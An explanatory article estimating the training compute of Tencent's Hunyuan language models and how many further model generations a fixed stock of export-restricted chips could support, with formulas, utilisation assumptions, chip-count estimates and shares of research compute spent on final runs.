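# How limited computing power sets the pace of new large language models, with Tencent's Hunyuan as the main case

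## What is a model generation, and how much computing does one take?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A developer sets these by running the program on an enormous body of text and adjusting them slightly after each batch, which takes weeks on thousands of specialised processors. The processors are expensive, and they are also hard for Chinese companies to buy because the United States has restricted exports of the fastest ones to China since October 2022. A company with a limited supply has to decide how often to train a new model and how large to make it.

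Tencent, the Shenzhen company that runs the messaging app WeChat, has faced that choice since it launched its first large language model, Hunyuan, in September 2023. Its executives have said publicly that their chips would last for several more generations of Hunyuan. How much that claim means depends on what counts as a generation and how much computing each one uses.

### The basic vocabulary

These processors are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI. From here on, "chip" means an accelerator. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of reference. The H800 is the version Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

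Engineers count a computer's arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words (four tokens make roughly three English words). In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each next one. Post-training then uses instructions, worked tasks and feedback to turn this text predictor into a model that answers questions or writes code. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it also needs chips, often the same ones used for training.

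For the purpose of counting chips, a generation is a new flagship model built on newly trained parameters. An update improves an existing model and takes much less computing. Tencent released a preview of its third-generation model, Hy3 (the company now shortens Hunyuan to Hy), in April 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, dates the official version to July. Both versions have 295 billion parameters. Tencent says that between them it gathered feedback from more than 50 products and scaled up post-training with better data, and it doesn't mention a second pre-training run. The two versions therefore count as one generation. The Hy4 preview, released on 29 August 2026, and the final version, released on 4 November, probably do too. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* gives the final version 770 billion parameters, the same as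 the preview, and ten weeks is a short time to train a new model from scratch.

### Why a model has two sizes

Every large Hunyuan model whose design Tencent has published since 2024 is a mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") network uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture of experts splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, leaving the rest idle.

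According to Tencent, 77 of the 78 layers in Hy4 preview each contain 256 such experts plus one shared expert. Each token passes through the shared expert and eight of the 256, so only 49 billion of the model's 770 billion parameters are active for any given token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic a token requires, while the total determines how much memory the model fills, since any expert might be needed next. Willison puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, about two bytes per parameter. Holding the parameters alone would take twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

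The active parameter count matters more than the total for estimating training compute, but headlines tend to give the total. Hy4 has 2.6 times as many total parameters as Hy3 but 2.3 times as many active parameters.

### Where the 6 comes from

The standard estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is easy to derive. Take one parameter and one token. On the way forward through the network, the parameter multiplies an incoming number and the result joins a running sum: one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Training then sends an error signal backwards. At each parameter the program has to work out two things, namely how the error would change if the parameter changed, and how it would change if the incoming number changed (the layer below needs this to make its own corrections). Each takes another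 multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP. Two and four make six, for every active parameter and every token.

*Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, gives the same figure. It doubles the number of connections for the forward pass, then multiplies by three to include the backward pass. For a mixture of experts, it counts only the connections in the active experts. Inference skips the backward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations, a third of the training figure.

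Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is a dense model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

### Tencent's own formula

For Hunyuan-Large, the mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024, the Hunyuan team used a different estimate:

C ≈ 9.59ND + 2.3×10^8 D

The team's reasons were the amount of computing attention needs on long passages and the sparse activation of a mixture of experts. Attention is the part of the network that compares each token with others in the same passage. Parameters produce the quantities being compared, and 6ND covers that work. It omits the comparison itself, which uses no parameters but takes more computing as the passage gets longer. In Epoch AI's list of layer types, the computing for an attention layer includes a term proportional to the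 length of the passage, and nothing in the layer's parameter count corresponds to it. The omission is negligible for short passages, but Hunyuan-Large accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once. Because only a fraction of its parameters are active, the uncounted work is large relative to the counted work.

Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters and trained on 7 trillion tokens, so ND is 3.64×10^23. The simple formula gives 2.2×10^24 FLOP, and Tencent's gives 3.5×10^24, or 60% more. Nearly all of the gap comes from Tencent's use of 9.59 instead of 6 as the coefficient of ND. The second term of its formula adds only 1.6×10^21 FLOP, about 0.05% of the total.

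Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, lists Hunyuan-Large at the higher figure and labels the estimate "Confident", which Epoch AI defines as a 90% chance of being within a factor of three. The higher figure is sensible for a single entry but can mislead in comparisons, because the 9.59 in Tencent's formula applies to one design. Tencent's next published model, TurboS, has only 7 attention layers out of 128. Another 57 are Mamba2 layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the passage. Applying Tencent's formula to TurboS would count attention work that TurboS mostly avoids. Comparisons between Hunyuan models are therefore safer with 6ND, which leaves something out of each in the same way.

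### From arithmetic to chip time

Training time equals the training compute, in FLOP, divided by the speed the chips sustain. An H800 peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Every training run falls well short of that peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

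At 25% utilisation one H800 delivers about 2.5×10^14 useful FLOP per second, and 3.5×10^24 FLOP takes 3.9 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish in 16 days. (Tencent has not published which chips trained Hunyuan-Large, or how many, so the H800 is a stand-in.) The answer moves a good deal with the utilisation one assumes:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours, Tencent's formula | Days on 10,000 H800s | Chip-hours, 6ND | Days on 10,000 H800s |
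|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.5 million | 27 | 4.1 million | 17 |
| 25% | 3.9 million | 16 | 2.5 million | 10 |
| 35% | 2.8 million | 12 | 1.8 million | 7 |

A utilization of 25% would look pessimistic against the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large distributed runs. Nvidia reported 41–42% for Nemotron-4 340B on up to 6,144 H100s, but Nemotron is dense, and Nvidia had its own unrestricted chips to work with. Amazon's Titan, also dense, reportedly took 48 days on 13,760 of Nvidia's older A100s. With its 6ND compute of 4.8×10^24 FLOP, that implies a utilization of 27%, close to the 25% figure.

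The closest comparison is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that another Chinese company trained on H800s. DeepSeek reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is 33% of what the chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and the figure falls to 22% when measured against the 8-bit peak that Epoch AI's database uses. A utilization of 25% is therefore plausible, and 15–35% covers most of what a developer with H800s might get.

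Dividing Tencent's larger FLOP count by DeepSeek's 33% would be a mistake, because the 33% is based on 6ND and leaves out work that the larger count includes. Scaling DeepSeek's reported chip-hours by the ratio of the two models' 6ND compute gives 1.9 million chip-hours for Hunyuan-Large, or about eight days on 10,000 chips. That assumes Tencent's engineers matched some of the most efficient training documented on this hardware, including its use of 8-bit arithmetic, so it is better read as a floor than as a best guess. The 3.9 million figure is, if anything, probably too high. On either estimate, the final training run of a model like Hunyuan-Large occupies 10,000 chips for one to four weeks.

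### The Hunyuan generations compared

The table lists the Hunyuan flagships whose size Tencent has published. Figures for the first model come from the South China Morning Post (2023), those for TurboS from the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), and those for Hunyuan 2.0 from TechNode's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0, its next-generation AI model* (2025).

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
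|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | September 2023 | over 100 billion | not published | over 2 trillion | at least 1.2×10^24, if dense |
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2×10^24 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 2025 | 560 billion | 56 billion | 16 trillion | 5.4×10^24 |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | December 2025 | 406 billion | 32 billion | not published | 1.9×10^23 per trillion tokens |
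| Hy3 | April 2026 (preview), July 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | not published | 1.3×10^23 per trillion tokens |
| Hy4 | August 2026 (preview), November 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | not published | 2.9×10^23 per trillion tokens |

The list may be incomplete. The TurboS paper compares TurboS's speed with that of an earlier model, Hunyuan-Turbo, but does not give Hunyuan-Turbo's size.

Training compute rose about two and a half times between Hunyuan-Large and TurboS. Almost all of the increase came from more than doubling the number of training tokens, as active parameters grew only 8%, from 52 to 56 billion. If compute is estimated as 6ND (six times active parameters times training tokens) for both models, the final run on 10,000 H800s at 25% utilisation would take 10 days for Hunyuan-Large and 25 for TurboS.

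Tencent stopped publishing token counts for its flagship models after TurboS, so there is no firm figure for the total compute used to train the later ones. The compute per token can still be estimated. Pre-training Hy3 on a trillion tokens takes about 14 hours on those same 10,000 chips, and Hy4 takes about 33 hours.

The number of active parameters in Tencent's flagship models fell 43%, from 56 billion in TurboS to 32 billion in Hunyuan 2.0, and then another 34% to 21 billion in Hy3, before rising to 49 billion in Hy4. Even Hy4, which Tencent presents as a large step up in scale, has fewer active parameters than Hunyuan-Large had almost two years earlier. The active share of the network fell with every model, from 13% in Hunyuan-Large to 6% in Hy4.

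Tencent's newer models scored higher on coding despite being smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025) gives a score of 6.0 for the previous model and 53.0 for Hunyuan 2.0. Hy3 preview, which is smaller still, scored 74.4. Post-training probably accounts for much of that rise, because it is where models learn to carry out long coding tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about pre-training.

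The base model, before any post-training, is a fairer test of pre-training. Tencent compared Hy3 preview's base model, which has 21 billion active parameters, with those of three Chinese rivals that have 32 to 37 billion. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Hy3's base model scored 87.4 and the rivals scored 87.7 to 88.2. On the MATH benchmark, it led with 76.3 against 71.2 for the best rival. These are Tencent's own measurements, and the rivals were all older models. Still, Hy3's base model kept up with bigger ones, mostly because of better methods and data.

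A model with fewer active parameters can still take as much compute to train if the developer uses more tokens. To match the training compute of TurboS, Hunyuan 2.0 would have needed 28 trillion tokens and Hy3 would have needed 43 trillion. The highest count Tencent has published for any Hunyuan language model is 20 trillion, for Hunyuan-A13B, a small 2025 model described in The Decoder's *Tencent's open source model Hunyuan-A13B combines fast and slow reasoning*. At 20 trillion tokens, Hy3 would have taken 2.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half of what TurboS took. Hy3's pre-training therefore quite possibly took less compute than that of TurboS, but Tencent has published nothing that confirms this or rules it out.

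The release date also does little to narrow the estimate of how much compute Hy3 preview took. Tencent (2026) dates the rebuilding of its training systems to February 2026 onwards, and Hy3 preview, the first model from the rebuilt systems, came out in late April. That leaves under three months for the final run. In that time, ten thousand H800s at 25% utilisation could perform 1.7×10^25 FLOP, three times the compute of TurboS.

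In its August announcement of Hy4, Tencent said that it had significantly expanded both the volume of data and the size of the model. If Hy4 trained on more tokens than Hy3, and each token required 2.3 times as much compute, then Hy4's pre-training took more than 2.3 times as much compute as Hy3's, whatever the two token counts were.

### What 6ND leaves out

The estimates in the table cover only the main pre-training run. For TurboS, later pre-training stages added about 2% to the 16 trillion tokens used in that run. The model trained on 300 billion more tokens in a finishing phase with a rapidly falling learning rate (the size of each correction), then on another 50 billion to extend the length of passage it can handle.

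Post-training can add substantially to the total. When DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the extra training took an estimated 6.1×10^23 FLOP, adding 13% to Epoch AI's figure for V3. Developers have put more computing into this stage since then. Tencent describes the post-training run for Hy4 preview as "substantially larger" than before but gives no number. For the newest models, 6ND on pre-training tokens therefore understates the total by an amount that outsiders cannot measure and that is probably growing.

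Smaller models also use chip time, although they do not count as generations. Hunyuan-A13B has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.6×10^24 FLOP by 6ND. That is almost three-quarters of the figure for Hunyuan-Large, which has four times as many active parameters. Tencent (2026) reports that Hy4 flash, released in November 2026 with 12 billion active parameters, slightly outperforms the August preview of Hy4, which has 49 billion. The post-training of Hy4 flash drew on Hy4, so Tencent had to train the larger model first. Creating Hy4 flash therefore took more computing than its size suggests.

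## How many generations can a fixed stock of chips train?

Training does not use chips up, so an H800 that has run for three weeks on one model can start on the next the same day. A fixed stock of chips supplies a certain amount of computing per day for as long as the chips keep working.

Training doesn't use chips up, so it is a little odd to say they will last for a number of generations. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's H800s would support at least two more generations of Hunyuan, according to Mundo Contact's *Tencent almacena chips de IA de Nvidia*. Ten thousand H800s at 25% utilisation can repeat a run of Hunyuan-Large's size (3.5×10^24 FLOP by Tencent's own formula) every 16 days, or about 22 times a year, and can do the same the year after. Lau's claim therefore makes sense only if each generation needs a bigger run than the one before, so that the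 stock eventually becomes too small.

A flow of computing limits how large a training run can be if it must finish by a certain date, and how many runs of a given size fit into a year. The second limit could affect Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer that rents its chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story published in The Business Times in November 2026, reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, citing a person who knows the company's operations. Moonshot could still train its next model on the chips it kept, but training would take longer. If computing alone set the interval between releases, and the next model stayed the same size, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half its flow from abroad.

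A shortage of chips delays updates less than new flagship models, because updates reuse a model that already exists. In the same month Z.ai, another Beijing developer, released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Its next flagship, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, had fallen behind schedule, partly for lack of chips and partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects limits on remote computing to affect mainly the large pre-training runs behind flagship releases.

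### Deriving the number

Suppose a company has K chips with peak speed p and achieves utilisation u. It gives a share s of the chips to the final run and will wait at most time T for the result. The most compute that run can use is then K·p·u·s·T.

Its present generation took C0. For each new one it wants g times as much effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods or data let a developer reach the same capability with less arithmetic. If it rises by a factor a per generation, the chips have to do only g/a times as much arithmetic as last time. The nth new generation therefore takes C0·(g/a)^n, and it fits as long as that is no more than K·p·u·s·T. Taking logarithms gives

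n = floor( ln(K·p·u·s·T / C0) / ln(g/a) )

where "floor" means rounding down, since half a generation is no use to anyone. If a is at least g, the runs stay the same size or shrink, and the stock sets no limit at all.

A hypothetical developer has 50,000 H800s, runs them at 25% utilisation, and accepts training runs of up to 100 days. It wants each generation to have four times the effective compute of the last, and C0 is Hunyuan-Large's 3.5×10^24 FLOP. In 100 days, the whole stock can do 1.07×10^26 FLOP, about 30 times C0, and a fifth of the chips can do about six times C0.

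| Generation | FLOP, no efficiency gains | Days on 50,000 chips | Days on 10,000 chips | FLOP, a = 2 | Days on 50,000 chips | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 3.5×10^24 | 3 | 16 | 3.5×10^24 | 3 | 16 |
| Next | 1.4×10^25 | 13 | 66 | 7.0×10^24 | 7 | 33 |
| Second | 5.6×10^25 | 52 | 262 | 1.4×10^25 | 13 | 66 |
| Third | 2.2×10^26 | 210 | 1,049 | 2.8×10^25 | 26 | 131 |
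| Fourth | 9.0×10^26 | 839 | 4,194 | 5.6×10^25 | 52 | 262 |
| Fifth | 3.6×10^27 | 3,355 | 16,777 | 1.1×10^26 | 105 | 524 |

Without efficiency gains, the whole stock allows two more generations and a fifth of it allows one. If efficiency doubles with each generation, the whole stock allows four and a fifth of it allows two. Rounding down to whole generations makes the limit stricter than it would be in practice. With a = 2, the fifth new generation on the whole stock misses the limit by five days, which would not be reason enough to cancel a flagship model.

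Some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. If utilisation is 15% instead of 25%, training the next generation on a fifth of the stock takes 109 days, so the formula allows no new generations. Using the simpler 6ND estimate of Hunyuan-Large's training compute (2.2×10^24 FLOP) gives the same answers when there are no efficiency gains, but adds one generation to each answer when a = 2.

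The number of generations grows only with the logarithm of the number of chips and the length of the run. With g = 4 and no efficiency gains, doubling either one adds half a generation, and a full extra generation takes four times as many chips. Cutting the growth per generation from four to two doubles the number of generations (before rounding) without adding chips. A company that says its chips will last for two generations therefore reveals little about how many it has unless it also says how much bigger each model will be.

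### How long can one run last?

The example's 100-day training run fits Tencent's recent release schedule. The previews of Hy3 and Hy4 came about 18 weeks apart, so a much longer run would not fit between them unless the two generations overlapped. Exame's *Tencent lança novo modelo e diz superar Z.ai e Moonshot* (2026) reports Tencent's claim that it has released a major version every two months on average since February, but that count must include updates.

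A company could let a training run go on for longer, but past a certain length this stops being worthwhile. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated that length in *The longest training run*. They assumed that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, buys its chips on the day the run starts, and keeps them to the end. Starting later leaves less time for training but buys faster chips for the same money.

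Let chips per dollar improve at a continuous rate h, and let the run last L years. The computing done by the deadline is then proportional to

L·e^(−hL)

In the product L·e^(−hL), L is the training time available, and the exponential is the penalty for buying chips early. The product peaks at L = 1/h, which is about 3.6 years with h estimated at 0.281 per year. That is too long to constrain any developer. But training methods improve too, and a developer largely fixes its method when the run begins. If methods improve at a rate m, the peak moves to L = 1/(h + m), or 1.2 years with m estimated at 0.541. A developer that trains for longer loses to a rival that starts later, with better chips and methods, and finishes on the same day.

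The estimate of m came from image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues suspected that some methods were improving faster. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and chips per dollar by a factor of 1.35. This lowers the limit to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A company that can't buy better chips gains better methods by waiting, but no better hardware, so h drops out and the limit becomes 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. Being cut off from new chips therefore makes long runs slightly more sensible. But 11 months is probably too long, because the derivation assumes the chips sit idle until the run starts. Tencent could use its chips to answer users' questions or run experiments in the meantime, so it would lose less by starting late.

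With no efficiency gains, extending T to 11 months allows three more generations instead of two on the whole stock in the example, and two instead of one on a fifth of it. At 8.6 months, the second generation on a fifth of the stock is right at the limit, since it takes 262 days.

Another reason to stay well below the ceiling is that nobody knows in advance when a better method will appear. Sevilla and colleagues argue that this uncertainty favours short commitments. Their model doesn't cover a developer that rents a small part of a large cloud. Such a developer would do best to wait until close to its deadline and then rent many chips for a short time, which a company with a fixed stock can't do.

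Leading developers have already used up much of the room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On that trend, runs will reach the length limit in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need more chips or faster ones to keep up the pace.

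### How much bigger does each generation have to be?

Competition pushes g up, because more training compute has generally produced more capable models and rivals keep adding it. Engineering doesn't require any particular value of g, and a company could keep training models of the same size forever and rely on better methods.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its update of 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI figure of about 4.5 a year for notable frontier models since 2010. It cautions that informal estimates dominate among the largest recent runs and that the interval for 2022–2024 alone runs from 1.5 to 11.8. The long-term trend is therefore well established, but the growth rate in any recent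 year is much less certain.

These numbers describe growth in raw compute, which is g/a in the formula, while g is growth in effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds efficiency gains of roughly three times a year and arrives at more than tenfold growth in effective compute. A company that wanted to match the frontier would therefore need g of about 15 a year with a of about 3, which keeps g/a at 5. In the example with g = 4 and a = 2, the raw size of the runs only doubles each generation, so a company training one generation a year would fall behind the frontier by a factor of 2.5 annually in raw compute.

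The trend is also per year, while g is per generation, so the number of generations depends partly on how much progress a company counts as one generation. The whole stock in the example allows a thirtyfold increase in raw compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the company reaches that limit in 2.1 years, whether it trains two yearly generations or four half-yearly ones that each grow by a factor of 2.2. With a fifth of the stock, it reaches the limit in 1.1 years. Years are the better unit for comparing companies because they don't depend on which updates a company calls a new generation.

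Tencent's training compute has grown more slowly than that of frontier models. Estimated as 6ND, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 between Hunyuan-Large and TurboS, and it quite possibly fell for Hy3. If raw compute grew by a factor of 2.5 per generation from now on, the example's whole stock of chips could train three more generations. A fifth of the stock could train only one more, because the second would take 102 days.

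Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Even on all 50,000 H800s, a run of that size would take 468 days.

### Broken chips, slow links and separate sites

When a chip fails in the middle of a training run, the others usually have to stop too, because each batch needs results from all of them before the next can begin. The developer then goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. According to Meta's logbook from training OPT, a 2022 language model, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, Meta could not train on 128 servers for more than one or two days without a failure that somebody had to find and fix by hand.

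Runs on more servers fail more often. Fifty thousand chips in servers of eight make 6,250 servers, almost 50 times as many as Meta used. If each server failed as often as Meta's did, the run would stop every half hour to an hour. This estimate is pessimistic because Meta's engineers were still learning to manage such runs, but it shows why a very large run needs automatic recovery and spare machines. The lost time is included in the formula as lower utilisation.

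Permanent chip losses have a fairly small effect on how many generations a fixed stock can train. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip available to Chinese companies, does not subtract burnt-out chips, and the cloud companies don't publish failure rates. Suppose a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, which is a deliberately high guess. After three years, 73% would be left. With g = 4 and no efficiency gains, this would reduce the number of generations the stock could train by less than a quarter of a generation. The lost chips would be hard to replace, however, because the United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

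Chips also become outdated while they still work perfectly. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. An H800 does the same arithmetic per second as it did when Tencent bought it, but at that rate a rival that spends the same sum three years later gets about 3.3 times as much.

Nvidia gave the H800 slow links to get under the 2022 export limits, which handicaps the chip from the start. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for H800s, lower than Epoch AI's usual assumption, because of their weaker memory and links. It assumes much lower utilisation still for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, because the model spends most of that stage producing answers. As post-training takes up a larger share of compute, the average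 utilisation across a whole generation probably falls.

The formula also treats all the chips in the share s as one machine, though they may be in several cities. Joining sites is difficult because each site has to combine its corrections with the others'. For a model with Hunyuan-Large's 389 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, one full exchange is 778 gigabytes, which takes about a minute over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a 16-day run consists of 100,000 steps, each step lasts 14 seconds, so the sites would spend most of their time waiting for the link unless the company paid for a much faster one or found a way to exchange less.

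Epoch AI nonetheless mentions spreading training over more clusters as an option for developers that can't extend their runs. If Tencent could not do that, and its 50,000 chips were split equally among five sites, each run could use at most 10,000 chips. The figures for a fifth of the stock would then apply even if every chip were used for training. Tencent could train five models at once, but none could be larger than a single site could train.

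The distance between a developer and its data centre is a smaller problem. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long connections make overseas chips unsuitable for large training runs by Chinese developers. A reader objected in the comments that this distance hardly affects training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are the likelier obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because the heavy data traffic is between the chips, and an engineer in Shenzhen only has to start the job and monitor it.

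### How many chips does Tencent have?

Tencent doesn't publish a count of its chips. The most widely quoted estimates come from Omdia, a market research firm. Longport's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* reports that Omdia put Tencent's 2023 purchases at 50,000 H800s. The example uses the same number, so its results are also a rough estimate for Tencent at the end of 2023.

There is some reason to doubt the figure of 50,000. APH Networks' *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone* gives the same figure for a single quarter and calls the chips H100s, which Tencent could not legally buy. Industry experts told Palazzolo (2023), in *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs*, that Omdia's breakdown by customer looked about right. But the breakdown is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that all Chinese buyers together bought about 116,000 H800s.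 Omdia's figures for Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba add up to 105,000, which would leave 11,000 for ByteDance, DeepSeek and everyone else. Either Tencent had fewer than 50,000 or the national total is too low.

The 2024 figure is much larger. Fortune (2024) reports Omdia's estimate that Tencent bought about 230,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100. Only Microsoft bought clearly more. However, Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* notes that Chinese customers got the cut-down H800 and H20. The H800 had been banned since October 2023, so nearly all of Tencent's chips must have been H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

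Analysts add up such a mixture by converting it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. Tencent's 230,000 chips from 2024 come to about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Each of its 50,000 H800s counts as one. Tencent also received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*, and each of these also counts as one because it is as fast as the H100 in arithmetic. The total is about 94,000 H100-equivalents.

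The table applies the same formula to these stocks, keeping g = 4, 25% utilisation and 100 days. The Hy4 row assumes 20 trillion training tokens, the same as for Hunyuan-A13B. The 6ND approximation then gives a C0 of 5.9×10^24 FLOP, excluding post-training.

| Stock in H100-equivalents | Counting from | Whole stock, no gains | A fifth, no gains | Whole stock, a = 2 | A fifth, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
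| 50,000 | Hunyuan-Large | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 94,000 | Hunyuan-Large | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 94,000 | Hy4, at 20 trillion tokens | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2.8 million (all of China) | Hunyuan-Large | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

Nearly doubling the stock adds no generation without efficiency gains and only one with them. Even all of China's computing, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents including chips rented abroad, would allow only five more fourfold steps. Counting from Hy4 gives almost the same results as counting from Hunyuan-Large two years earlier, as one would expect of a company whose stock has grown slowly and whose models have improved without needing much more computing to train. But if Hy4 used 40 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock would not be enough for even one more fourfold step.

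The 94,000 probably overstates what Tencent could put into a single run. The H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth for its speed, which suits it to inference, and Lau said in 2023 that Tencent would use its best chips for training and the rest for lighter work. Using H20s for inference frees H800s for training, and so raises s more than K. The size of s is a separate question. Denain and Wu put final runs at 10–23% of research computing costs at three other developers.

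In other respects 94,000 is too low. It excludes the older A800s, Chinese-made chips, rented chips, and the H20s that Tencent ordered in early 2025. TrendForce reports that this order was worth billions of yuan but doesn't give the number of chips. The figure correctly excludes the 100,000 chips that Tencent had arranged to lease from Oracle, because Oracle has cancelled the deal, according to The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says*.

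The stock isn't really fixed, either. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Some of that money went on buildings and ordinary servers, and Tencent doesn't say how much went on chips. But to keep up fourfold growth per generation only by buying chips, it would have to quadruple its stock each time.

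## How much of the stock goes to training new models?

The final training run for a new flagship model uses a fairly small part of a company's chips. Meanwhile, the company needs chips for its engineers' experiments and for answering users' questions. Tencent also needs them for its advertising systems and for cloud customers who want to rent them.

In the formula, s is the share of the chips that a run occupies while it lasts. The run's share of a year's chip time is usually lower, because the chips are used for other work once it ends. A developer that used every research chip for final runs for just over five weeks would use 10% of its research computing for the year on them.

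### What final runs cost

The best figures come from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the cost of training the models the companies released. They also compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Assuming 25% utilisation, Hunyuan-Large's 3.9 million chip-hours would cost $6–12 million. If utilisation could be 15% to 35%, the range widens to about $4–20 million.

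To handle this uncertainty, they ran the whole calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation, a price and any unpublished FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges. The spread of the answers gave the error bars. Each run applied the same price and utilisation to all the models, on the grounds that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Separate draws for each model would have let errors cancel out, making the error bars too narrow. They also matched spending to models released a quarter later, because the computing comes before the release.

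Final training runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $480 million), 22.6% at MiniMax (roughly $32 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (roughly $27 million).

Three companies is a small sample, and each figure has its own weakness. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the video models, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on video. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's total spending at $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI elsewhere puts it at $142 million for the last nine of them. If the second number is right, MiniMax's 22.6% share is too high. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers and omits its own machines, so its 12.3% share is probably a little high too.

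The OpenAI figure comes from press reports about documents shown to investors, which included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that research costs spread over "multiple years" were spread over two. The largest training run in the estimate was GPT-4.5's, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the top of every range, it would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion. The exact percentages are uncertain, but only a very large error would make final runs the main expense.

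Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the final run's share of FLOP is higher than its share of spending. Spending is still the better measure for dividing up a stock of chips, because a chip that sits idle between two experiments is unavailable to anyone else.

### What the rest buys

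Much of the remaining 77–90% goes to trial runs at smaller scale. A trial with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the computing. For Hy4, assuming 20 trillion training tokens, such a trial would occupy 10,000 H800s for under seven hours, and a hundred of them would use as much computing as the final run. Developers need trials at several sizes because a method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one. The last trials before a big run are often called derisking runs.

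Developers also use chips to produce synthetic data, which is text generated by existing models for training a new one. They use other chips to train models that fail, or that work but are never released.

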